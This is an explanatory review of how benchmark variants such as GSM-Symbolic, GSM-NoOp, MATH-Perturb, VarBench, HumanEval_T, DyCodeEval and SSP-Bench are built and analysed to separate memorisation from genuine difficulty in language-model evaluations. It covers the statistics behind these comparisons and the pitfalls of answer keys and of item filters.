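To find out how uncertain each estimate was, Długosz and colleagues resampled the data and refitted the model up to 2,000 times. At the 5% level, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, all of them drops. (A quicker approximation, which they used at first, had given ten.)

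Testing 20 models at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm even if there are no real differences. The Holm-Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. Phi-3.5-mini's 0.013, for example, becomes 0.25. Only Phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant after the correction.

The correction is meant to identify which individual models dropped beyond reasonable doubt, so finding only one out of 20 does not refute the Apple paper. In the same rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Eight drops were significant before the correction, many more than the one expected by chance. The 20 results are not independent, since all the models answered the same 100 originals, but the pattern makes it likely that the variants were harder than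 the originals for most of these models.

### The variants contain larger numbers

An obvious reason is that the ranges in the template for Sophie's problem exclude the original total and answer. Ivanova and colleagues pointed this out and tried to estimate the effect. They gave two small models thousands of bare addition problems and measured how accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. From this they calculated the chance of getting all three sums in Sophie's problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was 82.1% with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. The difference of 4.5 points is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9.

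For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same calculation gave a difference of only 0.8 points, and Apple had found no drop for that model. But the estimate for Phi-3.5-mini is probably too high. The model solved 88% of the originals, which would be surprising if it got the sums wrong 13% of the time in a problem this short.

The Apple team had also looked into arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. It chose number ranges close to the original values but had to widen them slightly to get enough variants. It concluded that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly" and that the models could handle it. In Gemma 2 9B IT's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants.

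That small change matters because a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. If a problem takes four calculations and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic would then account for about 2.3 of the 7.9 points that the model lost.

Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the original questions and the variants. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. At the value where the gap is largest, the share of numbers at or below that value is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals.

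They then gave each question a digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. An extra digit adds about one to this sum. One variant of Sophie's problem has Valeria with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a total of 238:

> Sophie: log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 5.1
>
> Valeria: log 71 + log 47 + log 30 + log 238 ≈ 7.4

When Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 added Valeria's first three numbers, it got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80 and replied that the problem contained an error. The wrong sum is an arithmetic slip, but the model also set up the subtraction backwards, which larger numbers don't obviously explain.

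With digit load added to the mixed model, *b* measures the difference between originals and variants with equally large numbers. The 50 variants of a template differ in digit load, so the procedure can use them to estimate how much larger numbers reduce accuracy, then check whether the original was easier than its numbers would suggest. For Phi-3.5-mini, each unit of digit load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so going from Sophie's numbers to Valeria's would roughly halve the odds.

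The table shows the eight models with a significant drop. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between originals and variants.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with digit load controlled | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
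| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Gemma 7B IT | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |

The drop is no longer significant in four of the eight cases, but it remains in all eight, with odds ratios still well below 1. For Phi-3.5-mini, larger numbers explain about half of the effect on the log-odds scale. For Gemma 2B they explain less than a fifth, and the result lost significance mainly because it was already close to the threshold.

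### Which models seem to rely on learnt patterns?

To look for other causes, Długosz and colleagues ran the eight models again with four different prompts. Two prompts reworded the solutions to the worked examples, and one of these also added headed sections for the given data and the quantity to find. The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer ran to do the arithmetic in place of the model.

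The effect was clearest in Phi-2, whose score on the variants rose from 46.0% with the headed sections to 66.6% with the simpler of the two program prompts. Its score on the originals was 63.0% with both. Długosz and colleagues concluded that Phi-2 understands the problems but has trouble with the arithmetic. Their explanation is convincing for the variants, but it doesn't fully explain why the model did so much better on the originals, because the drop remained large after they controlled for digit load. Phi-2 may also have memorised some of the original answers. It also had a gap of three to six points on GSM1k, where the new answers were about as large as the old ones.

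Mathstral 7B and the base version of Gemma 2 9B did significantly worse on the variants only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and larger numbers did not account for the drop. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for it except patterns learnt in training. If a model has seen many GSM8K solutions in their usual wording, worked examples in that wording might well help it more on the original problems than on the variants.

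The evidence for this is thin. When the example solutions were only reworded, Gemma 2 9B still scored 67.0% on the originals and 61.5% on the variants. The odds ratio was 0.50 instead of 0.43, so most of the drop remained, although it was no longer statistically significant. The gap almost closed only with the headed sections, where the scores were 72.0% and 71.2%. Mathstral 7B showed the same pattern, with a drop of 4.3 points after the rewording and 0.3 with the headed sections. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that a drop that vanishes with a new prompt could also come from extreme sensitivity to format. Neither model's original result remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

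The other models' results also lack a single explanation. Gemma 2B's gap persisted after the rewording but disappeared with the headed sections, perhaps because listing the data first helped the model match each number to what it described. Llama 3 8B's score on the originals fell from 55% to 21% with the simple rewording and to 16% with the headed sections. The model often gave no answer to these two prompts, so the scores are weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

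### What a non-significant result leaves open

All the models in the rerun have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is newer than those in the Apple study. Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's four models because of cost and practicality, so Apple's results are the only evidence for the negligible drop for GPT-4o. Their digit load is a crude measure of arithmetic difficulty because it ignores fractions and decimals and rates 200 + 300 as slightly harder than 187 + 296.

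A non-significant result does not mean that a model did equally well on both sets. Phi-3-medium's odds ratio was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 1.56, which is compatible with a serious drop, no drop or a small gain. If the model had a 91% chance of solving a template's original problem (odds of 10 to 1), this interval would put its chance of solving a variant between 57% and 94%.

The core set is the weak point because it has only one original for each template. Generating another thousand snapshots would make the variant average more precise but leave the core score as uncertain as before. More templates would help. If the Apple team had turned all 1,319 of GSM8K's test problems into templates of similar quality, the standard deviation between snapshots for Gemma 2 9B IT would have been about 0.8 points instead of 3.0, and a drop of two or three points would have stood out.

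The ranges are easier to fix. For Sophie's problem, Ivanova and colleagues suggest 4 to 40 blocks, up to 20 each of stuffed animals and rings, and 4 to 40 bouncy balls. The template can then produce the original problem, and 14 balls in a tube is more plausible than 200.

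## GSM-NoOp and MATH-Perturb: variants that change the task

Some variants change the task by adding or altering a condition. A remembered solution helps less with these than with variants that change only names and numbers, but a lower score can also mean that the new task is harder.

### Extra clauses that matter

Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* also includes versions of its problems with one or two extra clauses. One base problem asks what a 60-minute call costs at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. In the version with one extra clause, the price drops further, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes. The version with two also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10.

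> base: 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31
>
> one extra clause: 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24
>
> two extra clauses: 24 × 0.75 = $18

Phi-3-mini, a small open model, scored 80.7% on the base variants, 63.4% with one extra clause and 37.5% with two. A model that had never seen GSM8K would also make more mistakes on longer problems, so this drop does not measure overfitting. The base problem takes four calculations and the version with one extra clause takes seven, including the subtractions that give the minutes at each price. A model that had memorised nothing and got each calculation right 98% of the time, independently, would solve 92% of problems with four calculations and 87% of those with seven.

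The Apple team observed that accuracy tended to fall faster as clauses were added, although the number of steps grows only linearly, and considered this consistent with pattern matching. But it also noted that a clause does not always add one step. In the phone problem, the first extra clause adds three calculations, while the second adds one and a condition to check. Without a measure of how much harder each clause makes a problem, readers can infer little about the cause of the decline from its shape. OpenAI's o1-preview showed no overall decline, scoring 92.7% with no extra clauses, 95.4% with one and 94.0% with two.

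### Extra clauses that do not matter

For GSM-NoOp, the Apple team added a clause that looks relevant but should not affect the answer ("no-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

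| Model | Base variants | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B IT | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |

All 25 models did worse with the irrelevant clause. Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, given in the paper as "over 65%" and measured from its score of 83.7% on the whole GSM8K test set. Measured from the base variants, a fairer baseline, the drop was 62.7 points. GPT-4o lost 31.8 points with an irrelevant clause but only 6.9 with two relevant ones, so the added length cannot be the main reason for the drop.

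The Apple team tried to fix the failure by changing the eight worked examples in the prompt. It first used eight solved versions of the test problem without the irrelevant clause. Scores hardly changed for most of the models it reported, though some weaker models improved a lot. It also tried examples from different GSM-NoOp problems, with solutions that ignored the added clause. Llama 3 8B did no better with these, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

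The team concluded that the models have a deeper problem that examples cannot easily fix. But eight versions of a problem without the clause do not show a model that it should ignore the clause. They might even lead it to treat the clause as relevant, since nothing else is new. The examples whose solutions ignored such clauses are a better test, but the paper discusses their effect on only two small models. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) had earlier found that an instruction to ignore irrelevant information helped models on a similar test.

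Some of the published examples are also less clear than the kiwi problem. In one, "we" buy ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each from a café, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The Apple team's answer is $60, because giving food away does not change what it cost. Both o1 models excluded the donated items and answered $39. That is wrong on a literal reading, but the word "if" suggests that the donation matters.

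### The 2026 re-run

In March 2026, researchers outside Apple tested whether ambiguity explained the drop. The Apple team had not released GSM-NoOp, so the researchers rebuilt it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 add an irrelevant clause to each of 1,000 base variants, using the published examples as a guide. After they removed malformed items, 945 remained.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 of the 945 clauses (12.4%) as truly irrelevant. One accepted clause is about unpaid leave in an earlier month than the one in question. In one rejected clause, a later review turns three of a basketball player's three-pointers into two-pointers. This plausibly changes the points total, so a model that took it into account would be marked wrong despite reasoning well.

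The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the unfiltered questions, they found almost the same drop as the Apple team. On the 117 accepted questions, the models lost 0 to 2 points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that the models had reasonably judged that the added information might matter.

The re-run is good evidence that faulty and ambiguous items can produce a large drop on their own. It is weaker evidence about Apple's items, which may have been clearer or less clear than the new ones. With 117 items and a score near 95%, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the re-run could have missed a small real drop.

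The two auditors agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Much of the disagreement may come from a difference in strictness, since one accepted 12% of the clauses and the other 36%. If the kappa refers to the choice between accepting and rejecting, it could be at most about 0.39 at those acceptance rates, and the lenient auditor must have accepted nearly 90% of the clauses that the strict one accepted. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection. But both auditors are language models, and no person checked whether they had rejected the right items.

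### How a filter can remove the hard items

A model used to audit clauses may label an irrelevant clause ambiguous because it mistakes the clause for a relevant one. The filter then removes the items that models get wrong. For example, a test might have 100 items, each with one irrelevant clause, of which 60 are easy to ignore and 40 are misleading. If the tested model wrongly uses half of the misleading clauses, its score drops by 20 points. If the auditor rejects 36 of the misleading clauses and 6 of the easy ones, 58 items remain and the tested model gets 2 of them wrong, so the measured drop is 3.4 points.

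In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt GSM-NoOp with more human involvement. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that left the calculation unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. A program then filled in the names and numbers, and people checked a random sample of the results. Qu and Gomes also wrote two kinds of harmless clause for comparison.

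| Version of the problem | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Base variants | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Harmless clause without digits | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Harmless clause with the distracting clause's numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Distracting clause | 78.0% | 55.6% |
| One extra clause that matters | 91.2% | 76.1% |

Comparing results with the harmless clauses separates the causes of Llama's 17-point drop. Extra text accounts for about one point, extra numbers for another four, and the meaning of the distracting clause for the remaining 12. Qu and Gomes examined the model's internals and traced the errors to the stage where it chooses which operations to perform. This fits either explanation, because a model would plan an extra operation whether it misjudged the clause or reasonably took it as a hint.

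The two reconstructions have opposite selection biases. The re-run kept clauses that a model classified as clearly irrelevant, which favours easy ones, while Qu and Gomes deliberately chose clauses that were hard to ignore. Qu and Gomes also tested older and mostly weaker models. The models of 2024 probably had a real weakness, though a smaller one than Apple's figures suggest, and there is no good evidence that it persists in Claude Opus 4.6. Testing people on the same questions would help settle the matter, but none of the three teams reports doing so.

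### MATH-Perturb: keeping the method or breaking it

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo et al., 2025) contains two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still solves the simple variant, while the hard variant looks almost the same as the original problem but needs a different and more difficult method. Both variants must have a new answer. Twelve doctoral students wrote the variants, and a second student checked each answer. The team also rechecked every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the key.

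One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people present in a particular order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original condition and answered 1/12.

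| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

All 18 models scored 5 to 32 points lower on the hard variants than on the originals. (The 16.49-point drop for o1-mini in the abstract is relative to the simple variants.) Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hard variants are more difficult than the originals, so these drops do not measure memorisation.

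The simple variants are more informative, because 164 of the original problems come from MATH's training set and 115 from its test set. A difficulty shift should affect both groups about equally, whereas memorisation should mostly affect the training group. Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy on the simple variants was 4.2 points lower than on the originals for the training group, but only 0.2 points lower for the test group. MetaMath's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training group and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on the test group. Without MetaMath, the average drop on the training group was still 3.0 points.

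On the hard variants, average scores drop 21 points for training problems and 18 for test problems. Most of the decline therefore has little to do with whether a model was likely to have trained on the original problem.

### Old methods applied to new problems

A model can also learn a method from many similar problems and use it where it no longer fits. To look for this, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers to hard variants and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. If 40% holds for all of o1-mini's errors, such errors account for roughly eight or nine of the 16 points it lost. But the sample is small, and they had to guess why a model went wrong.

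One of o1-mini's errors is fairly convincing evidence that it was following the original problem. That problem asks for all integers *n* with ⌊*n*²/4⌋ − ⌊*n*/2⌋² = 2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The variant replaces the divisors 4 and 2 with 9 and 3 and asks only for the smallest such *n*, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini did the mathematics correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, as if the question still asked for all of them.

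When models got the hard variants wrong, they rarely gave the original problem's answer. o1-mini did so in nine of its 60 errors, and most other models did so in fewer than 10% of theirs, so a check for memorised answers would miss most of these errors.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. On the simple variants, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 58.4% to 83.2%. On the hard variants, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved, so its score stayed at 78.5%. The worked solution may have misled the model, but some answers would probably have changed on a second attempt without it, and the team did not report such a repeat run.

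### Newer models

No one appears to have published MATH-Perturb results for the leading models of 2026. Huang and colleagues have added DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to their online leaderboard, but these all date from early 2025. Meanwhile, the original MATH problems have become too easy to separate the best models. Gemini 3 Pro led Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for 500 MATH problems, with 96.4% when it closed to new models.

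*RIDE* (2025) tests somewhat newer models, including GPT-5, on competition problems rewritten to be harder. Scores fell by an average of 21.73% in relative terms across 23 models, and GPT-5's score fell too. The paper presents the drops as validation of its method, which is fair if the aim is to make harder problems, but they are not evidence of overfitting.

The most recent results come from *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a competition to predict which correct answers survive changes to the problem. One kind of change adds a premise that contradicts the rest, so the correct answer is that the problem has no solution. On olympiad problems, this was the decisive change in 43% of cases, while rewording and other surface changes were decisive in 10% or less. These percentages come from only seven problems.

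In a larger test with 164 contradictory problems checked by people, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and gave the original answer in 44% of them. Qwen3.5-4B reached its 16,000-token limit in 79% of attempts. Both are small models, and a higher limit might have helped. The result also makes GSM-NoOp harder to interpret, because ignoring a clause that seems out of place helps a model there but would make it fail here.

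### Stating what a variant holds constant

Anyone who writes a variant needs to check its answer key and say what the change keeps from the original, because what is kept determines what a lower score can mean. The simple variants in MATH-Perturb keep the solution method, so a drop may indicate memorisation if the difficulty has not changed. GSM-NoOp is supposed to keep the answer. The hard variants in MATH-Perturb and the phone problem's extra clauses keep little more than the topic and most of the wording, so a drop on them mainly shows how well a model handles a harder task.

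To check that an added clause is irrelevant, a benchmark's author can ask several people to solve the new problem without seeing the original, and keep the problem if they agree on the expected answer. This would retain problems with a tempting clause that people recognise as irrelevant, even though a model might label them "ambiguous". Reporting scores on the rejected problems too would show how much the result depends on the filter.

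Another option is to build the problem so that the added clause cannot affect the answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generate problems from graphs of linked quantities and insert distractions at chosen points. With such a graph, a problem writer can check whether the answer depends on an added quantity instead of relying on judgement. The distractions affected both the tested models' choice of steps and their arithmetic. A person still needs to check the wording, because a clause that is irrelevant in the graph may seem relevant in the finished text.

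## Variants outside mathematics: VarBench, HumanEval_T and safety tests

A template is useful only if the evaluator can get the right answer to each new item without relying on the models under test. In arithmetic, a formula gives the answer. Some factual questions work nearly as well, since a program can generate questions and answers from a table of capital cities. But a model that can name the capital of France may be unable to name the capital of Palau, so a lower score on such variants need not mean that it had memorised the original question. Most commonsense questions have neither a formula nor a table, so a person or another model has to judge every new answer. Programming tasks are easier to vary because answers are checked by running the model's code against tests, which stay valid as long as the code has to do the same thing.

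### VarBench: one method for four benchmarks

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *VarBench*, made variants of GSM8K and of three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and TruthfulQA.

For GSM8K, a language model replaced the numbers in each problem with named blanks and wrote a short Python function to compute the answer. Experts checked that the function gave the original answer for the original numbers. The model then proposed a range for each blank, but people had to change about 60% of the ranges. They also corrected 15% of the functions. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The model suggested any whole number from 1 to 100 for the blue fibre, and the checkers restricted it to even numbers so that the number of white bolts would also be a whole number.

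The table shows accuracy on the original items and then on the variants, averaged over five snapshots.

| Model | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6% → 62.1% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.0% → 42.6% | 63.7% → 58.2% | 74.9% → 72.4% | 57.9% → 57.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.8% → 39.2% | 61.9% → 59.6% | 76.3% → 71.9% | 51.8% → 51.3% |
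| Gemma 7B | 52.0% → 26.9% | 61.2% → 54.4% | 72.5% → 66.4% | 45.5% → 43.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 36.3% → 16.8% | 60.6% → 55.2% | 69.6% → 65.7% | 42.8% → 40.1% |

Qian and colleagues took the large drops on VarBench's variants of GSM8K as a sign that many models had trained on the GSM8K test problems. Contamination can explain only a small part of these drops, because the same models lost far less on GSM1k, a newly written test set designed to match GSM8K. GPT-4o lost 0.2 points on GSM1k and 19.5 on the VarBench variants, while Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 and 36.6 points respectively.

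The variants are harder than the originals. In one original problem, Davos buys 2 shirts at $30 each with a 40% discount. In the variant, he buys 52 shirts at $13 each with a 59% discount, and Llama 3 8B Instruct set up the calculation correctly but multiplied 0.59 by 676 wrongly. Another problem asks for the cost of pizza for 39 people when each pizza serves three, which takes exactly 13 pizzas. Its variant has 235 people and pizzas that serve six, so the solver must also round 39.17 up to 40. A third variant has the answer key 0.3377778, which a model that sensibly rounds to 0.34 would not match. Qian and colleagues read 428 of Llama's failures and found errors of arithmetic, logic, copying and rounding, as well as replies with no answer, but they did not publish a count for each type.

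### A question about inventions

No formula produces the answer to a question from ARC, so Qian and colleagues varied the answer options and left the question alone. A language model suggested up to ten new right options and ten new wrong ones for each question, and experts checked that each was on the correct list. Here is one of the original items:

> Which technology was developed most recently?
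>
> cellular telephone, television, refrigerator, airplane

The answer is the cellular telephone. The new correct options include a smartphone, a 3D printer and an electric car. The new wrong options include a radio, a bicycle, a steam engine and a vacuum cleaner. Choosing one of ten correct options and three of ten wrong ones gives 10 × 120 = 1,200 possible variants.

The answer key is correct for most of the 1,200 combinations. For example, a 3D printer is newer than a radio, a bicycle and a steam engine. But if the options are an electric car, a radio, a bicycle and a vacuum cleaner, the key is "electric car", although electric cars were on the road in the 1890s and powered vacuum cleaners appeared around 1901. A checker who looks at one option at a time can easily miss this, because "electric car" sounds recent. A program with a table of dates could check every combination, but someone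 would still have to decide which date to enter for the electric car.

The difficulty changes too. Choosing between a 3D printer and a steam engine is easier than choosing between a mobile phone and a television. Other draws may be harder, because the original right answer tends to be the most obvious one. A CommonsenseQA item asks where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, and its answer is a bank. The new right options include an embassy and a data centre. The wrong ones include a museum, which might well want a secure door. For these tests the evaluator computed the probability the model assigned to each option, so a model could lose marks when the correct option was less typical, even if it had never seen the original item.

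Machine-written answer options may also make a test easier, as the results on TruthfulQA suggest. The benchmark's original wrong answers are things people really believe or repeat. For a question about what happens if you eat a pomegranate, one is the myth about spending winter in the underworld. The language model's new wrong answers included turning invisible and growing blue hair. When Qian and colleagues tried a simpler replacement of the answers as a control, Mistral 7B v0.3 rose from 42.8% to 75.1%, and every other model they tried also improved. They suspected that the machine-written answers were responsible.

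The cause of the drops of a few points on ARC and CommonsenseQA is therefore unclear. They could come from mild contamination, less typical answers or faulty answer keys. On TruthfulQA, where the drops were near zero, easier options could be hiding some contamination. Shuffling the original options made almost no difference, which rules out only memorisation of the answer's position.

### HumanEval_T: covering combinations with few items

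HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks. Bradbury and More (2024), in *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design*, turned ten of them, chosen at random, into templates and called the result HumanEval_T. One task is to find out whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Its template has three blanks with three possible fillings each:

- the list contains numbers, float values or measurements
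- the limit is a threshold, a minimum distance or a tolerance
- the things to compare are values, elements or data points.

That makes 27 combinations. Combinatorial test design is a software engineering method for testing programs that have too many combinations of settings to try them all. Many faults depend on a single setting or on two settings together, so a tester can choose a small set of cases in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. Nine items are enough for this template. Each cell in the grid below is one item and shows what to compare.

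| List of | threshold | minimum distance | tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| numbers | values | elements | data points |
| float values | data points | values | elements |
| measurements | elements | data points | values |

Each filling appears exactly once with every filling of the other two blanks. This takes at least nine items, because each item covers only one of the nine pairings of list and limit. The reduction in items grows quickly with the number of blanks. Ten blanks with three fillings each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 items can cover every pair of fillings.

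Bradbury and More made five versions of each template. For this template, five is enough to use every filling but covers at most 15 of the 27 pairs. They grouped the versions into five sets of ten tasks and wrote tests for each version by hand. Their score is the average share of tests passed, so a partly correct program earns partial credit.

| Model | Original ten tasks | Average of the five sets | Lowest set | Highest set |
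|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 75.9% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.5% | 86.2% | 72.2% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 93.7% | 79.7% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Bradbury and More concluded that HumanEval had probably leaked, while calling the results inconclusive. The sets were supposed to be interchangeable, yet Claude's scores on them differ by almost 24 points, twice its gap to the original. With ten tasks, failing one completely costs ten points. (The paper describes Llama 3.1 as consistent, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but its five published scores have one of 5.9.)

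Three of the four models did better on the original tasks than on any of the five sets. If the original wording were no different from the rest, each model would have about a one-in-six chance of doing so, so three out of four is suggestive. But all four models answered the same ten tasks, and the original wording may be the clearest. "Data points", for example, could be read as pairs of coordinates, which would call for a different program.

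### DyCodeEval: a new story around the same program

HumanEval_T changes a few words in each task. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) changes the whole setting but keeps the original solution and tests. The method is based on metamorphic testing, in which testers don't know a program's correct output but know how it should respond to a certain change in the input. In DyCodeEval, changing the setting should leave the correct program unchanged.

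Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting in four steps:

1. It proposed 50 scenarios, such as fraud detection at a bank.
2. It gave each input of the program a meaning within the scenario. The type of each input, such as a list of whole numbers, came from the existing tests.
3. It rewrote the task to fit.
4. It answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the old and new tasks mean the same, and whether the original solution solves the new one. Unless both answers were yes, the process started again.

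One HumanEval task is to split a string of words separated by commas or spaces and return the words. In the new version, a developer of a recommendation system must split a user's post into words to suggest events. The tests can stay the same because the function still receives a string and returns a list. But the new text includes the phrase "preserving each distinct word", which a programmer might read as an instruction to remove duplicates. A program that removed them would fail any test with a repeated word.

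In manual checks, 95% of the rewritten tasks were consistent with the originals. The figure fell to 83% when the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote them. Even at 95%, faulty variants could account for up to five percentage points of the gap between core and variant scores.

Chen and colleagues also trained two small models on the test items and compared them with the untrained versions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts passed all the tests.

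| Model | Three attempts at the original task | One attempt at each of three variants |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the test | 82% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the test | 88% | 24% |

The training raised scores on the originals by more than 50 points but slightly lowered scores on the variants, perhaps because training on so few tasks made the models worse at programming in general. The versions without this training score four or five points lower on the variants than on the originals. The variants may be harder, since their stories add text that the solver has to ignore, but HumanEval could also have been in these models' earlier training data.

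Chen and colleagues looked for contamination in other models by plotting scores on the original problems against scores on the variants. Most models lay close to a straight line, and the deliberately contaminated ones lay far from it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell outside the 95% band on both HumanEval and MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. It is reasonable to suspect contamination, because variants that are harder for every model would move the whole line rather than one point. However, a model that is unusually bad at picking a task out of a story would also lie far from the line.

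With 50 scenarios and 50 sets of meanings for each, two runs have a 1 in 2,500 chance of giving a task the same scenario and meanings. This variation protects against memorised text but not against template-level learning, since every version needs the same program. Training data can easily contain that program under another description. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) compares MBPP's task of writing a function for the perimeter of a square with a prompt from a synthetic training set that also asks for the perimeter of a square.

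### SSP-Bench: new items for safety, security and privacy

The answer key in a safety test is a judgement about how a model ought to behave. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new items for four such tests and compared the resulting rankings with those on aiXamine, a fixed-question leaderboard they had helped to build. They used the same test definitions, source material, validation rules and item-selection method in every run, while the random seed changed the topics, retrieved passages and wording.

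| Test | What the model should do | Source of the new items | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuse a harmful request or answer it safely | Reports of AI incidents, older attack prompts | 1,768 |
| Hallucination | Answer correctly or decline | Wikipedia | 1,281 |
| Over-refusal | Answer a harmless question on a sensitive subject | Wikipedia, older harmless prompts | 684 |
| Privacy | Withhold personal details | Legal and medical texts with invented details | 5,000 |

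Strictly speaking, only the privacy items come from templates. For the other tests, a language model wrote new questions from the source material. Each question had to stay within the subject of the test, have an answer that the source supported, and pass a quality check by another language model. A question can still be unclear even if the source supports its answer. For example, one published item asks which style of schooling became the main focus of African education under colonialism, and someone without the Wikipedia passage could defend several answers.

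Two people also labelled 200 safety items and 200 over-refusal items. They agreed on 93.5% of the safety items, mostly differing over borderline requests, and both judged 198 of the over-refusal items harmless. The difference between the two types can still be small. For example, a question about how a fictional lobbyist might combine emotional appeals with misinformation is a published safety item, while a question about how anti-vaccine groups exploit fear to spread false stories is an over-refusal item.

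Deniz and colleagues selected items on which models disagree. They scored each item's ability to separate models as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models in a selection panel that pass it, so the score is highest when half of them pass. This selection makes the new tests better at ranking models, but it also means that a lower score on them than on aiXamine is not evidence of overfitting. Comparing rankings is fairer, and the ranked models were not in the selection panel.

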